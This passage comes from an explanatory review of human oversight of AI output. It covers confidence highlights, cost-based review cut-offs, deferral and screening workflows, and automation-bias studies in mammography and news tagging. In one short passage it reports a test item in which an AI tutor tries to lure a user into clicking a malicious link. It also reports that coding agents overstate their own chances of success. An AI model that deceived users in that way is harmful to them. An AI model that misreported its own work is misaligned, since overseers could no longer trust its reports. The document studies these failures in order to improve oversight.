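To test the effect on people, the team asked 63 students to judge whether answers to arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions were right. Each student judged ten answers, with up to two minutes for each. One group saw the colours, and the other saw the same answers without them. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

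| | With highlights | Without highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 47 s | 62 s |
| Right answers recognised | 84% | 79% |
| Wrong answers recognised | 55% | 72% |

The students worked about a quarter faster with highlights but missed far more errors. The five-point gain on right answers is small compared with the variation between students and could easily be due to chance. The 17-point loss on wrong answers is much less likely to be due to chance, assuming the groups were about the same size.

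The highlights show that an answer uses the facts in the question, but an answer can use all of them and still be wrong, for example by adding two numbers that should be multiplied. Purple text in the Accenture experiment had the same weakness, because it marked matching terms rather than correct statements. Students may have taken the highlights as proof of sound reasoning, or spent less time on the steps between them.

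Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights would still improve overall accuracy in practice, because models are usually right. If 90% of the answers were right and people behaved as they did in the study, they would judge about 81% of answers correctly with highlights and 78% without. But they would miss 45% of the errors with highlights and 28% without, which makes highlights a poor choice for a reviewer whose job is to find errors.

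## Sorting whole items into accept, review and incomplete

Marks inside a text help only if someone reads the text. An organisation with thousands of study abstracts, invoices or code changes can't have people read everything, so it may use the AI's confidence to decide which items a person sees. The simplest workflow accepts items above a cut-off and sends the rest to a reviewer. The right cut-off depends on how serious errors are and how good the reviewers are.

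### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that an item is correct, L the loss from an uncaught error, c the cost of a review and d the chance that a review catches an error. Accepting the item unread costs (1 − p) × L on average. Reviewing it costs c plus the loss from errors the reviewer misses, which is (1 − p) × (1 − d) × L. Review is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × d × L > c

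or, put as a cut-off, when p is below 1 − c / (d × L).

Suppose an uncaught error costs €100 and a review costs €4. If reviewers catch 80% of errors, they should see every item with p below 0.95. If they catch only 40%, the cut-off drops to 0.90. Weaker reviewers should see fewer items because each of their reviews prevents less damage for the same €4.

The cut-off also depends on the loss. When d is 0.8, it is 0.50 for an error that costs €10 and 0.995 for one that costs €1,000. In *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, Lonkar (2026) derives a similar rule and concludes that no single cut-off suits all the fields of a financial document. A wrong letter in a description does little harm, while a lost minus sign turns a payment into a receipt.

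Reviewers can also introduce an error into a correct item, with probability e. Review is then worthwhile when (1 − p) × d × L − p × e × L exceeds c. Even an e of 2% lowers the first cut-off from 0.95 to about 0.93.

If reviewers have time for only a fifth of the items, they should start where a review prevents the most loss for the time it takes, which isn't always where p is lowest. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this argument, but its benchmark gives only modest support. With 20% of items reviewed, ranking by risk alone did almost as well as ranking by review value on one measure, and the advantage of review value on another depended on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer could fix.

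The value of p has to come from evidence. To be 95% confident that a group of items has an error rate below 5%, someone has to check 59 of them and find no errors. For an error rate below one in a thousand, Lonkar puts the number of checks at about 2,995. The number rises if the items resemble each other, like invoices from one supplier. A firm can also set the cut-off from labelled examples, as CARE does.

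The rule treats d as fixed, but reviewers choose how hard to look based on how reliable they think the AI is. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models this choice. Suppose finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and an uncaught error takes up 600 minutes later. Checking then saves time only if the AI's error rate is above 5 / (600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that level, a reviewer who knows the true rate and checks optimally lets errors through at a rate of 0.85%, however often the AI is wrong. A more accurate AI therefore speeds up the work, but it doesn't reduce the rate of uncaught errors until its own error rate falls below 0.85% and checking is no longer worthwhile.

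Lijo also tested the effect of telling a reviewer the wrong error rate. An AI reviewer checked AI-written briefs containing nine figures from company filings. When its prompt gave an error rate ten times too low, it checked seven fewer figures and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when the prompt gave the true rate. People may react less sharply. Still, an inflated p could both keep faulty items away from reviewers and make reviewers careless with the items they do see.

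### Classifiers that may decline to answer

The cost rule is based on an older idea. Chow worked out in 1970 when a classifier, software that assigns items to categories, should decline to answer instead of guessing. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives the rule, which is to decline if the probability of the most likely category is at most 1 − c, where c is the cost of declining and an error costs 1. If declining costs €4 and an error costs €100, c is 0.04 and the cut-off is 0.96, the same as the review rule gives for a perfect reviewer (d = 1).

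Later researchers developed this into "selective prediction", in which a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. When the system answers more cases, its answers usually contain more errors. *READY or Not* (2026) traces this history and applies the idea to business AI agents, which either finish a case or pass it to a person.

Chow assumed that the probabilities were known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues showed that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. With language models, the prompt can also change the estimate. In *When Policies Change Probabilities* (2026), four AI code reviewers gave less useful probabilities when the prompt also described a high cost for mistakes. Applying the same cut-off to the probabilities they gave under equal costs led to smaller losses for all four.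 It therefore seems better to ask a model only for a probability and to apply the costs in ordinary software. This saved little reviewing, though, because the strict cut-off approved at most 2.25% of the code.

Researchers usually test selective prediction by simulation, assuming that people handle the cases an AI declines as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, checked this assumption with 259 US clinicians. Each read nine descriptions of hospital patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each of three possible causes. The first three cases came without AI. For the other six, one group saw the AI's score for every cause. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores and a few correct ones.

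These are the results for the decisions on which the AI was wrong or would have deferred:

| | No AI | All scores shown | Doubtful scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the scores eliminated almost all of the increase in unneeded treatments but none of the increase in missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken "defers to you" to mean that the AI had found nothing, even though they had all ticked a box confirming that the phrase did not mean this. Because the cases without AI always came first, tiredness could also explain part of the rise in missed treatments. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which scores to withhold, so a real system would make more mistakes about which ones to withhold.

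Telling people that the AI has deferred can also help. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked people whether wildlife camera images contained an animal. On images that the AI had found doubtful, people were significantly more accurate if they learned that it had deferred but didn't see its guess. The clinicians could mistake the AI's silence on one question for a "no" while reading its answers to the others, but here each image needed only one answer.

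### Three models screening the literature

Researchers who write systematic reviews first read thousands of titles and abstracts to decide which studies to keep. *Multi-AI Model Triage in Literature Reviews Concentrates Human Review* (Witkowski, Martin and colleagues, 2026) used agreement between models to reduce this work. Three models screened 26,778 records from five medical reviews. Two were small open models, and the third was GPT-5-nano, which the team calls its frontier model although it is the smallest version of GPT-5.

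The workflow excluded a record if all three models excluded it, kept it if all three kept it, and sent it to a person if the models disagreed. It settled between 48% and 79% of records without human review. In the two reviews with precise criteria, it settled 57% to 62% and still found at least 99% of the relevant studies.

In one broader review, on genetic tests for cancer, people had kept 38% of the records that all three models excluded. The harm was limited because most of the automatic decisions in that review were to keep a record. But the result shows that agreement among models is weak evidence of a correct decision when they all misjudge the same records.

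The team also tried a simpler cross-check, in which one small model re-screened everything GPT-5-nano had excluded. In a review on chronic liver disease, this raised recall (the share of relevant studies found) from 0.963 to 0.989, which would cut missed studies from 37 to 11 per 1,000 relevant ones. In the cancer review, recall rose from 0.941 to 0.973.

Witkowski and colleagues report that cross-checking GPT-5-nano against a small model recovered 60% to 75% of the missed studies in reviews where the two models made different mistakes, though the rate calculated from the recall figures for the cancer review is about 54%. In the other reviews, cross-checking recovered only 5% to 26%, because the small model usually repeated GPT-5-nano's mistakes.

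The recovery rate is the second model's d in the review rule. A team can measure it on records that people have already screened by counting how many of the first model's misses the second model catches. A less accurate model that fails on different records may be the better cross-check. The team would also need to count the irrelevant records that the second model sends back, since someone has to read them. Witkowski and colleagues' conference abstract doesn't give that number.

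The workflow treats a unanimous "keep" and a unanimous "exclude" alike. But wrongly keeping an irrelevant study only wastes some reading time at the next stage, while wrongly excluding a relevant one can change the review's conclusions, so exclusions should need stronger evidence. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) argues more generally that a single cut-off can't account for mistakes with unequal consequences.

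### What people add to low-confidence items

Sending doubtful items to people makes sense only if people can resolve them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. The questions covered science, logic puzzles, long texts, fact-finding and detecting deceptive AI behaviour. GPT-5-mini had answered each question 20 times, stating its confidence each time. The team picked the questions with the lowest confidence scores from each of eight collections and used 122 of them in the final test.

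Paid online workers, about three per question, answered with or without help. Those with help saw the model's two most likely answers and a short explanation of each. The table gives the share of correct answers, depending on whether GPT-5-mini's own answer was right:

| | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) | All 122 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 100% | 0% | 37.7% |
| People alone | 43.5% | 19.3% | 28.4% |
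| People who saw the top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% | 38.3% |

Seeing the two answers raised accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second gain could be due to chance. Xu and colleagues see the smaller gain as a sign of over-reliance, and 61% of responses did follow one of the model's suggestions when it was wrong. Judging by the published margins of error, the difference between the two gains is about 12 points, give or take 14, so it could also be due to chance. The suggestions didn't make people less accurate on the questions the model got wrong.

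Designers can go badly wrong by relying on a low p alone. In these results, people who saw the suggestions corrected 24.6% of the model's wrong answers but replaced 39.1% of its right ones with wrong ones, so giving them a question raised the chance of a correct answer by only 0.6 percentage points. If an error costs €100, that gain is worth 60 cents, much less than a €4 review, even though the model was wrong on most of these questions. Without the suggestions, handing over the questions would have lowered accuracy by nine points. Experts would probably do much better on the science questions, which would change the result.

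The model's confidence also failed to identify the questions on which people could help. Across 952 test questions, people were right and the model wrong on 8.9%, so sending exactly those questions to people would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%. Routing by confidence reached 69.3% at best. On the deception questions, the model's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

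Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people only about those with a confidence below 0.8. This seemed to help with questions that chain several facts together. The majority answer was right on 11 of 20 such questions, compared with 9 for people alone and 6 for the model. But the method failed on all 17 deception questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The software split the question into ten about gardening, the supposed topic of the lesson, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. High confidence on every part doesn't make the overall answer reliable if the split leaves out the question that matters.

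### Missing inputs need a third action

A reviewer can't supply a missing input, such as a blood pressure that nobody has measured, so d is zero for errors that result from the gap. The review rule then never leads to a review, and a workflow that can only accept or review would accept the item. The workflow needs a third action, obtaining the missing information.

A similar calculation shows when that is worthwhile. Let g be the cost of asking, s the chance of getting a usable answer, and p′ the chance that the item is correct once the answer is in. Asking pays when

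s × (p′ − p) × L > g

If p is 0.6, p′ is 0.95, s is 0.7 and L is €100, asking is worth up to €24.50, which is enough for a phone call but perhaps not for a new scan. Asking is also only worthwhile if the answer could change the decision. For example, if a trial has an age limit of 80, there is no point in requesting an 83-year-old's missing liver tests.

Software can choose the right action only if it records why a value is absent. Lonkar wants separate labels for missing, illegible and not applicable, because a blank field could mean any of them. Someone has to request a missing page or rescan an illegible one, but can ignore a field that doesn't apply.

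Some tools label doubtful and missing information separately but lose the distinction when they combine the labels into a verdict. Dhas, Govindarajaperumal and colleagues (2026), in *Which Articles Still Need Human Eyes?*, describe screening software from their company, MadeAi, that labels each inclusion criterion relevant, irrelevant, doubtful or unavailable. The software then combines these labels into a verdict of relevant or irrelevant and a score from 0 to 10, and people check only the studies with high scores. A study that might qualify but has a thin abstract could therefore score low and go unchecked, when its full article should be fetched.

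The team reports an accuracy of 99% to 100% when people checked the articles scoring 7 or more, which made up 37% to 74% of the three collections they tested. But accuracy is a generous measure here, because if a tenth of the articles are relevant, a tool can miss one in ten of the relevant ones and still be 99% accurate.

### TrialTriage and patients with incomplete records

*TrialTriage, a Semiautonomous Prescreening Workflow for Resolving Ambiguity* (Kern, 2026) uses the third action as the basis of a workflow that screens patients for early trials of cancer drugs. According to studies Kern cites, existing software for matching patients to trials can't classify 20% to 25% of candidates because data are missing or unclear. The software usually sets these patients aside for someone to sort out later.

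TrialTriage works like this:

1. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the patient's description and extracts seven items: the diagnosis, age, general fitness and four blood values.
2. Fixed rules compare them with the trial's limits. A patient is eligible only if the record shows that all seven criteria are met. Otherwise the patient is either not eligible or, if required data are missing or unclear, ambiguous.
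3. For ambiguous patients, the software emails the trial's investigator and asks for the missing details. It sends a reminder after 24 hours and hands the case over for manual review after 48.
4. The model checks whether a reply contains usable information. If it does, the rules classify the patient again. The investigator approves all final decisions.

Using fixed rules for the verdict prevents the model from treating a missing blood value as probably fine, though the model can still misread a record.

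Kern tested the workflow on 90 fictional patients generated by three language models, with equal numbers in each category. TrialTriage classified all 90 correctly. It took about two or three minutes per 30 patients, while five experienced reviewers took ten minutes on average for one set of 30 and were right 96.7% of the time. In two of their five mistakes, the reviewers decided cases that should have stayed open. One reviewer rejected a patient with no bilirubin value on record, and another accepted a patient with no fitness score.

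The perfect score is weak evidence of how the rules would perform on real patients, as Kern acknowledges. The models wrote the cases, each two or three sentences long, from the same seven criteria that the rules use. In the first run on one of the three sets, more than half of the results also failed to match the answer key, because the rules recognised "pancreatic adenocarcinoma" but not "pancreatic cancer". Kern fixed the rules and then counted the final results on the same cases. A hospital's records would contain many more such variations, with no answer key to show which ones the rules missed.

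The email loop, the most original part, had the smallest test. Kern played the investigator for six ambiguous patients and supplied useful data for four, whom TrialTriage then correctly classified as eligible. For the other two, Kern replied that the information wasn't available, and they stayed ambiguous. The test shows that the software works as designed, but it doesn't show that busy investigators would answer. If they don't, each case waits 48 hours before anyone reviews it by hand. In a study Kern cites, a 48-hour processing delay meant that 20% of patients had started another treatment before the trial team heard about them.

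### Colour ratings for coding tasks

Coding agents, which change software with little supervision, can sort tasks three ways before starting work. Cognition's *Devin 2.1* (2025) introduced green, yellow and red ratings for how confident its agent, Devin, is that it can complete a task. Cognition's current documentation applies them to a list of planned tasks. Green means Devin can do the task alone, yellow means it has questions for a person and will rate the task again once they are answered, and red means the task is best left to a human engineer.

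A yellow rating marks a missing input and comes with the questions needed to obtain it. According to the documentation, answering them often turns the rating green. This doesn't yet show that the answers help the agent succeed, because it may only become more confident. Testing this would require comparing success rates on similar yellow tasks with and without answers.

Cognition reports that tasks rated green were twice as likely as those rated red to end in a merged pull request, a code change that the project accepted. That could mean 80% against 40%, or 20% against 10%, and a firm should let the agent work alone only in the first case, if at all. The company gives no figure for yellow. Developers who saw a green rating may also have been more willing to accept the code, and accepted code can still contain bugs.

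Independent evidence on other agents is discouraging. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. They then had each model estimate the chance of success, either before the work, from the task and the existing code, or afterwards, with the finished change in front of it. The last three rows give the chance that a random success got a higher estimate than a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5:

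| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Ranking: before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Ranking: after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Ranking: after the work, told to look for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and their estimates barely separated successes from failures. Seeing the finished code didn't improve the estimates. They were slightly better beforehand, perhaps because a plausible solution makes a model more confident, but with 100 tasks the difference could be chance.

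Telling the models to look for bugs made them less overconfident. With the ordinary prompt, 72% of failed tasks got an estimate of at least 70%. The bug-hunting prompt reduced that share to 45%, so nearly half of the failures would still be green if green started at 70%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the prompt lowered all the estimates by about the same amount, which a firm could do by recalibrating the scores. Newer models may judge their work better, but the table shows why a buyer should ask for the success rate for each colour and the share of failures rated green.

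Token probabilities don't offer an easy alternative for rating a whole program. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) reports that tokens from an older model, CodeLlama, had an average probability of 0.962 in programs that passed their tests and 0.956 in programs that failed. The gap was wider for the least certain tenth of the tokens, 0.703 against 0.651. Most of a faulty program is ordinary, predictable code, so an average over the whole program hides the few places where token probabilities were low.

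## Errors that carry no mark

A coding agent may rate a task green and then fail at it, and a checker may leave a wrong sentence unmarked. Marks on other content can make this worse if reviewers assume unmarked content is safe. Researchers measured this risk in breast screening and online news before chatbots became common.

### Cancers that the software left unmarked

Computer-aided detection software prints marks on a breast X-ray where it finds possible signs of cancer. In a British trial, 50 screening staff read 180 cases twice, once with marks from a system called R2 ImageChecker and once without. The marks had no significant effect on how many cancers the staff caught or how many healthy women they called back. But the software missed only about 16 of the 60 cancers, too few to show how staff behave when it misses one.

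In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) therefore gave 20 readers from the trial 60 new cases, half of them cancers. The software had marked 10 of the cancers correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked nothing in the other 9. Its flag recall was 33%, compared with roughly 70% in the trial, and the team didn't tell the readers about the change. The readers caught so few cancers that the team then asked 19 other readers to judge the same X-rays without the software.

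| Type of case | Correct decisions with the software | Correct decisions without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, no marks | 21% | 46% |
| No cancer, some marks | 92% | 87% |
| No cancer, no marks | 94% | 88% |

The groups differed most on cancers without marks. Six of the 30 cancers were probably invisible on the X-rays. Excluding those six, readers with the software caught 33% of the unmarked cancers, compared with 54% for readers without it.

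These gaps probably overstate the effect of the missing marks. The team couldn't assign readers at random, because it planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. Readers with the software also caught fewer of the correctly marked cancers, and ignoring unmarked X-rays can't explain that. The difference could be chance, but these readers also made fewer false alarms, so they may have been less willing to call patients back in general. If this accounts for nine points in every row, the gap for unmarked cancers shrinks from 25 points to 16. Lower qualifications don't seem to explain the difference between the groups, since 12 of the 20 readers with the software were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 without it.

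It was reasonable for the readers to trust an unmarked X-ray, given what they had seen before. Between 8% and 25% of the unmarked cases in the trial's three sets were cancers, compared with a third in the new set.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two ways a lack of marks could mislead. Readers may stop searching sooner when they see none, or they may notice something ambiguous but dismiss it because the software didn't mark it. The second would be a misuse of the software, which its makers designed to show where to look, not to judge what is there.

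Later experiments had similar results. *The message matters* (2024), a study of mammogram reading, summarises earlier work in which people missed more cancers when the software failed to highlight them, or highlighted the wrong area, than when they had no software.

### False headlines without a warning

Facebook began putting a "disputed" tag on some false news stories after the 2016 US election. Fact-checkers can't keep up with everything people post, so most false stories had no tag. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) tested whether the tags made untagged stories more believable.

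In their first experiment, 5,271 Americans rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines. One group saw no tags. The other saw tags on six of the false headlines, and the team varied which six, so that each false headline appeared both with and without a tag. The tags lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average rating rose to 0.229 for false headlines without a tag, and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These effects are tiny, perhaps because many people overlooked the small tag.

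The second experiment used a large red "FALSE" stamp and asked 1,568 social media users which of 32 headlines they would consider sharing. One group saw the stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines. A third group also saw "TRUE" on 12 of the 16 true ones. The last two rows of the table combine stamped and unstamped headlines in those proportions:

| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
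|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | (none) | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |
| True, stamped | (none) | (none) | 46.0% |
| All false headlines | 29.8% | 21.1% | 17.0% |
| All true headlines | 40.9% | 44.5% | 43.3% |

When "FALSE" was the only stamp used, people became more willing to share false headlines that didn't have it. They were still less willing to share false headlines overall, because three-quarters of them had the stamp.

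As with the X-rays, people had some reason to trust an unstamped headline. In the "FALSE" group, 16 of the 20 unstamped headlines were true, compared with half of all the headlines. Pennycook and colleagues show mathematically that anyone who updates beliefs correctly should trust a headline somewhat more if it has no warning, as long as fact-checkers might have looked at it. This reasoning is sound on average, but it also leads people to put more trust in the few false headlines that have no warning.

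The same applies to flags on AI output. In the first section's example of a report with 100 sentences, 10 of them wrong, the system flagged 12 sentences, including 6 of the wrong ones. That leaves 4 errors among the 88 unflagged sentences, an error rate of 4.5%, compared with 10% for the whole report. A reviewer can spend less time on an unflagged sentence than on an average one, but would be wrong to skip it if an error would have serious consequences.

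### When flags do more harm than good

Whether flags help overall depends on how many errors they cover and how much reviewers neglect the rest. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this. Suppose reviewers catch 35% of errors without flags. With flags, they catch 70% of the flagged errors but only 15% of the unflagged ones. Out of 10 errors, they would catch:

| Flag recall | Flagged errors caught | Unflagged errors caught | Total caught |
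|---|---|---|---|
| No flags | (none) | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 5.6 | 0.3 | 5.9 |
| 40% | 2.8 | 0.9 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

At a recall of 80%, the flags are clearly worth having. At 40% they barely help, and at 20% the reviewers would do better without them. To find the break-even point, let b₀ be the share of errors that reviewers catch without flags. As before, a and b are the shares of flagged and unflagged errors that they catch with flags. Setting r × a + (1 − r) × b equal to b₀ gives

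r* = (b₀ − b) / (a − b)

Here r* is 0.20 / 0.55, or about 36%. Flags with a lower recall do harm.

This formula assumes that flagged and unflagged errors are equally hard to find without flags. In practice, a checker may flag the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones. It is then better to compare each kind of error with and without flags. If flags raise detection of the flagged errors by g and lower detection of the unflagged ones by n, the break-even recall is

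r* = n / (n + g)

With the invented numbers, n is 0.20 and g is 0.35, which again gives a break-even of 36%. For false headlines in the sharing experiment, n is 6.4 points and g is 13.7 points, so the break-even is 32%. For the accuracy ratings, it is about 21%. Pennycook and colleagues similarly warn that tags do net harm if they cover less than a third of false headlines.

Recall this low is realistic for some AI checkers. Fox and colleagues' pipeline flagged only 25% of the benchmark notes that had an omission, although it did better on real notes. If reviewers neglected unflagged notes as much as in the invented example, they would do worse with such a checker than with none. If they don't neglect unflagged notes, n is zero and even a checker with poor recall does some good, apart from the time it takes.

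How much reviewers neglect unflagged text may also depend on the checker's recall, the share of errors it flags. Reviewers who keep finding unflagged errors will probably learn not to trust unflagged text. With an excellent checker, they may stop reading that text, but it will contain few errors for them to miss. The most dangerous checker may be one that worked well for months and then got worse, perhaps because someone changed the model or the type of document. The mammogram readers were in this position, since they had learned to use the software when it missed far fewer cancers.

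### Tests with AI-generated images and text

Recent experiments have looked for the same effect with labels on AI-generated images. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect* (2026), showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, six with AI-generated or AI-altered images and six with real photographs. In two of the three groups, three of the AI images had the label "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants then judged whether the event in each post had happened.

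Either label lowered the rating of an AI image by about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ratings of images without a label rose by 0.019, about a fifth as much. By the formula above, labels would reduce belief in fake images overall if they covered more than about 17% of those images.

But most of that gain may have gone to real photographs, whose ratings rose by 0.024. Unlabelled AI images gained only 0.011, which could be chance. If labels mainly make people trust genuine photographs more, that is a second benefit of labelling. Pawelczyk and colleagues acknowledge that the study was too small to settle this. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two larger survey experiments, with 11,044 people in total, which also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic. They also found that labels on AI images made people less likely to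 believe true claims shown with the images.

People can draw the wrong conclusion from a missing mark even when no mark was needed. Höltervennhoff, Schwedes and colleagues (2025), in *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, asked 1,354 people in the United States and the EU to judge posts that combined a claim with an image. When AI images were labeled, participants found false claims with human-made images more credible than when no images were labeled. The missing label correctly showed that a human had made the image, but participants seem to have treated it as support for the claim. A reviewer using a tool that checks only whether citations exist could similarly assume that an unflagged citation supports its sentence, when the check shows only that the source is real.

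These studies measured people's belief in short posts, and a professional reviewer has more time and more reason to look for errors. The evidence on AI-written text is less worrying so far. The clinicians who tested CARE didn't seem to neglect omissions it hadn't flagged, and some translators in QE4PE went back to checking every sentence. But the clinicians had helped write the study, and the Accenture team didn't report a result for the errors it planted but left unhighlighted.

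*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews studies of how people handle wrong AI answers. Nearly all of these studies measure whether people rely on the answer, but few record whether people became suspicious or checked anything. An experiment on neglect needs to do more than count the errors people accept. It should include the same error in three versions of a document: one where the error is flagged, one where only other passages are flagged, and one with no flags. The difference between the last two versions is n.

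### What a blank can mean

Plain text can have at least three meanings in a document with marks. These examples come from an invented AI-written reply to a patient:

| Meaning of the blank | Example | What the reviewer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Checked and sound | The dose matches the clinic's record | Skim it |
| Not checked | A test result from a scanned letter that the software couldn't read | Check it against the letter |
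| Not checkable | "It may help to bring a relative to the appointment" | Judge whether it is good advice |

If all three look the same, reviewers have to guess, and they often guess wrong. In the second headline experiment, Pennycook and colleagues told the "FALSE" group that both unchecked headlines and headlines found to be true would have no stamp. Afterwards, 38% of that group said the unstamped headlines had passed a check. Only 6% gave the correct answer, that they could be either, but the survey didn't list that option, so people had to write it in.

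Google put a version of these marks into its chatbot, Gemini. A user could click a button under an answer to have Google Search look for web content about the answer's statements. Google's *View related sources & double-check responses from Gemini Apps*, an older help page, explained the colours. Green meant the search found content likely to be similar to the statement. Orange meant it found content likely to be different from the statement, or found nothing relevant. No highlight meant there wasn't enough information to evaluate the statement, or the statement wasn't meant to be factual.

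Gemini's feature marked supported statements in green, so unmarked text didn't have to mean "checked and sound", which was an advantage over a tool that only flagged problems. But unmarked text could still mean either that a check had failed or that no check was needed. The feature also skipped tables and code. If someone asked for a comparison of five countries, Gemini might put the populations in a table, where a wrong figure would stay unmarked even if it was easy to look up.

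Orange could also mean either that the web contradicted a statement, which was then probably wrong, or that nobody had written about it, in which case it might be fine. Even green was weak evidence that a statement was correct, since Google's *Gemini Apps FAQ* warned in 2025 that content shown as similar might contradict the answer or be inaccurate itself.

The feature appears to be gone. Google's current help page, *View related sources from Gemini Apps*, describes only links to sources and related content, with no colours. Google's help index used to list the page on double-checking. It now lists only the page on related sources, under a heading that still begins with "Double-check". Google doesn't seem to have announced or explained the removal.

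Users can still open the links and check an answer themselves, but a link shows only that a page is related to part of the answer, and some answers have no links. Users no longer get a verdict on each statement, so green marks can't make a wrong sentence near them look reliable, but an orange mark can't warn users about it either.

### Labelling what nobody has checked

The most direct remedy is to give unchecked text its own label. The headline experiment tested a similar remedy by adding "TRUE" stamps, so that a missing stamp could only mean "not checked". The share of people who thought unstamped headlines had passed a check fell from 38% to 16%. People who saw the added stamps were also less willing to share unstamped false headlines than people who saw no stamps at all, so the extra trust in those headlines disappeared.

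However, people also became warier of true headlines without a stamp. This wariness is mostly desirable in a reviewer, since nobody has checked the unstamped text, but it takes time. If software can check most of a document, it seems better to mark only the unchecked text, as suggested earlier for the Accenture colours, perhaps with a grey "not checked" label. The headline experiment didn't test this.

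The wording of the label also needs testing, because "The model defers to you" may have misled the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues. The label "Nobody has checked this dose" is harder to misread.

A general notice that the checker may miss errors probably won't help reviewers much. Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they reviewed. Specific descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail looked more promising, and in one study they helped people catch errors in three kinds of task. A note such as "this tool doesn't check tables or look for omissions" should therefore be more useful than "this tool can make mistakes", although it can cover only weaknesses the developers know about.

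### Checking a sample of the unmarked text

To measure what share of errors its checker flags, a firm needs someone to check some of the unflagged text too, because all the missed errors are there. This argument is based on arithmetic rather than on an experiment with reviewers.

Suppose a firm produces 100 reports like the one in the earlier example, with 10,000 sentences in total. The checker flags 1,200 sentences, and reviewers confirm that 600 of them are wrong. A careful person checks a random sample of 200 from the 8,800 unflagged sentences and finds nine errors, or 4.5%. This suggests about 396 errors among the 8,800, so flag recall is about 600 / (600 + 396), or 60%.

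With nine errors in 200 sentences, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 8%, which puts recall between 45% and 77%. Even the low end is above the 36% break-even point in the invented example. The result also depends on how careful the sampler is. If the sampler misses half of the errors, the plain text contains about 792 errors, and recall is only 43%. The sampler should therefore have the source documents and more time per sentence than an ordinary reviewer.

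Checking a sample of 200 sentences corrects very few errors directly, but repeating the check would show the firm if recall drops. Reviewers may not notice a drop themselves. After the first mammogram experiment, ten of the 20 readers returned a questionnaire. Four of the ten thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the trial, though the proportion had roughly doubled. Five found its marks more useful than before, because there were fewer distracting ones.

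### Judging before seeing the marks

If reviewers finish their own check before any marks appear, a blank can't make them stop searching. Asking them to check first isn't enough. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' study were told to look at the X-rays in the normal way before looking at the software's output, but they had the printed marks in front of them from the start, and nobody recorded a first judgement.

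Recording a first judgement isn't enough either, because people can still abandon it. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, people answered alone first but often still dropped their own answer for the AI's bad advice. A review tool could save the errors reviewers find in the first pass and require a reason for dropping any of them. This would also address the second risk that Alberdi and colleagues describe, in which a reader sees something suspicious but dismisses it because it has no mark.

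A study of chest X-rays suggests how much marks can add after a first look. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use for interpretation*, doctors accepted the software's finding for 78 of 117 lesions (67%) that they had missed without it. Of the 13 lesions the software missed, 12 were found by at least one human reader. This is a lenient test, since only one of several readers had to find each lesion, but it shows that people can often see what the software can't.

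In the invented example, reviewers would catch 3.5 of 10 errors in the first pass. If they then saw flags with a recall of 40%, the flags would mark 2.6 of the remaining 6.5 errors. Accepting two-thirds of those flags would add 1.7, for a total of 5.2 errors, compared with 3.7 when reviewers see the flags from the start. The gain depends on reviewers reading the first pass as carefully as they would without a checker, and they may not if they know that flags are coming. Reviewers would also have to go through the document twice, which removes much of the time saving that led the firm to use AI.

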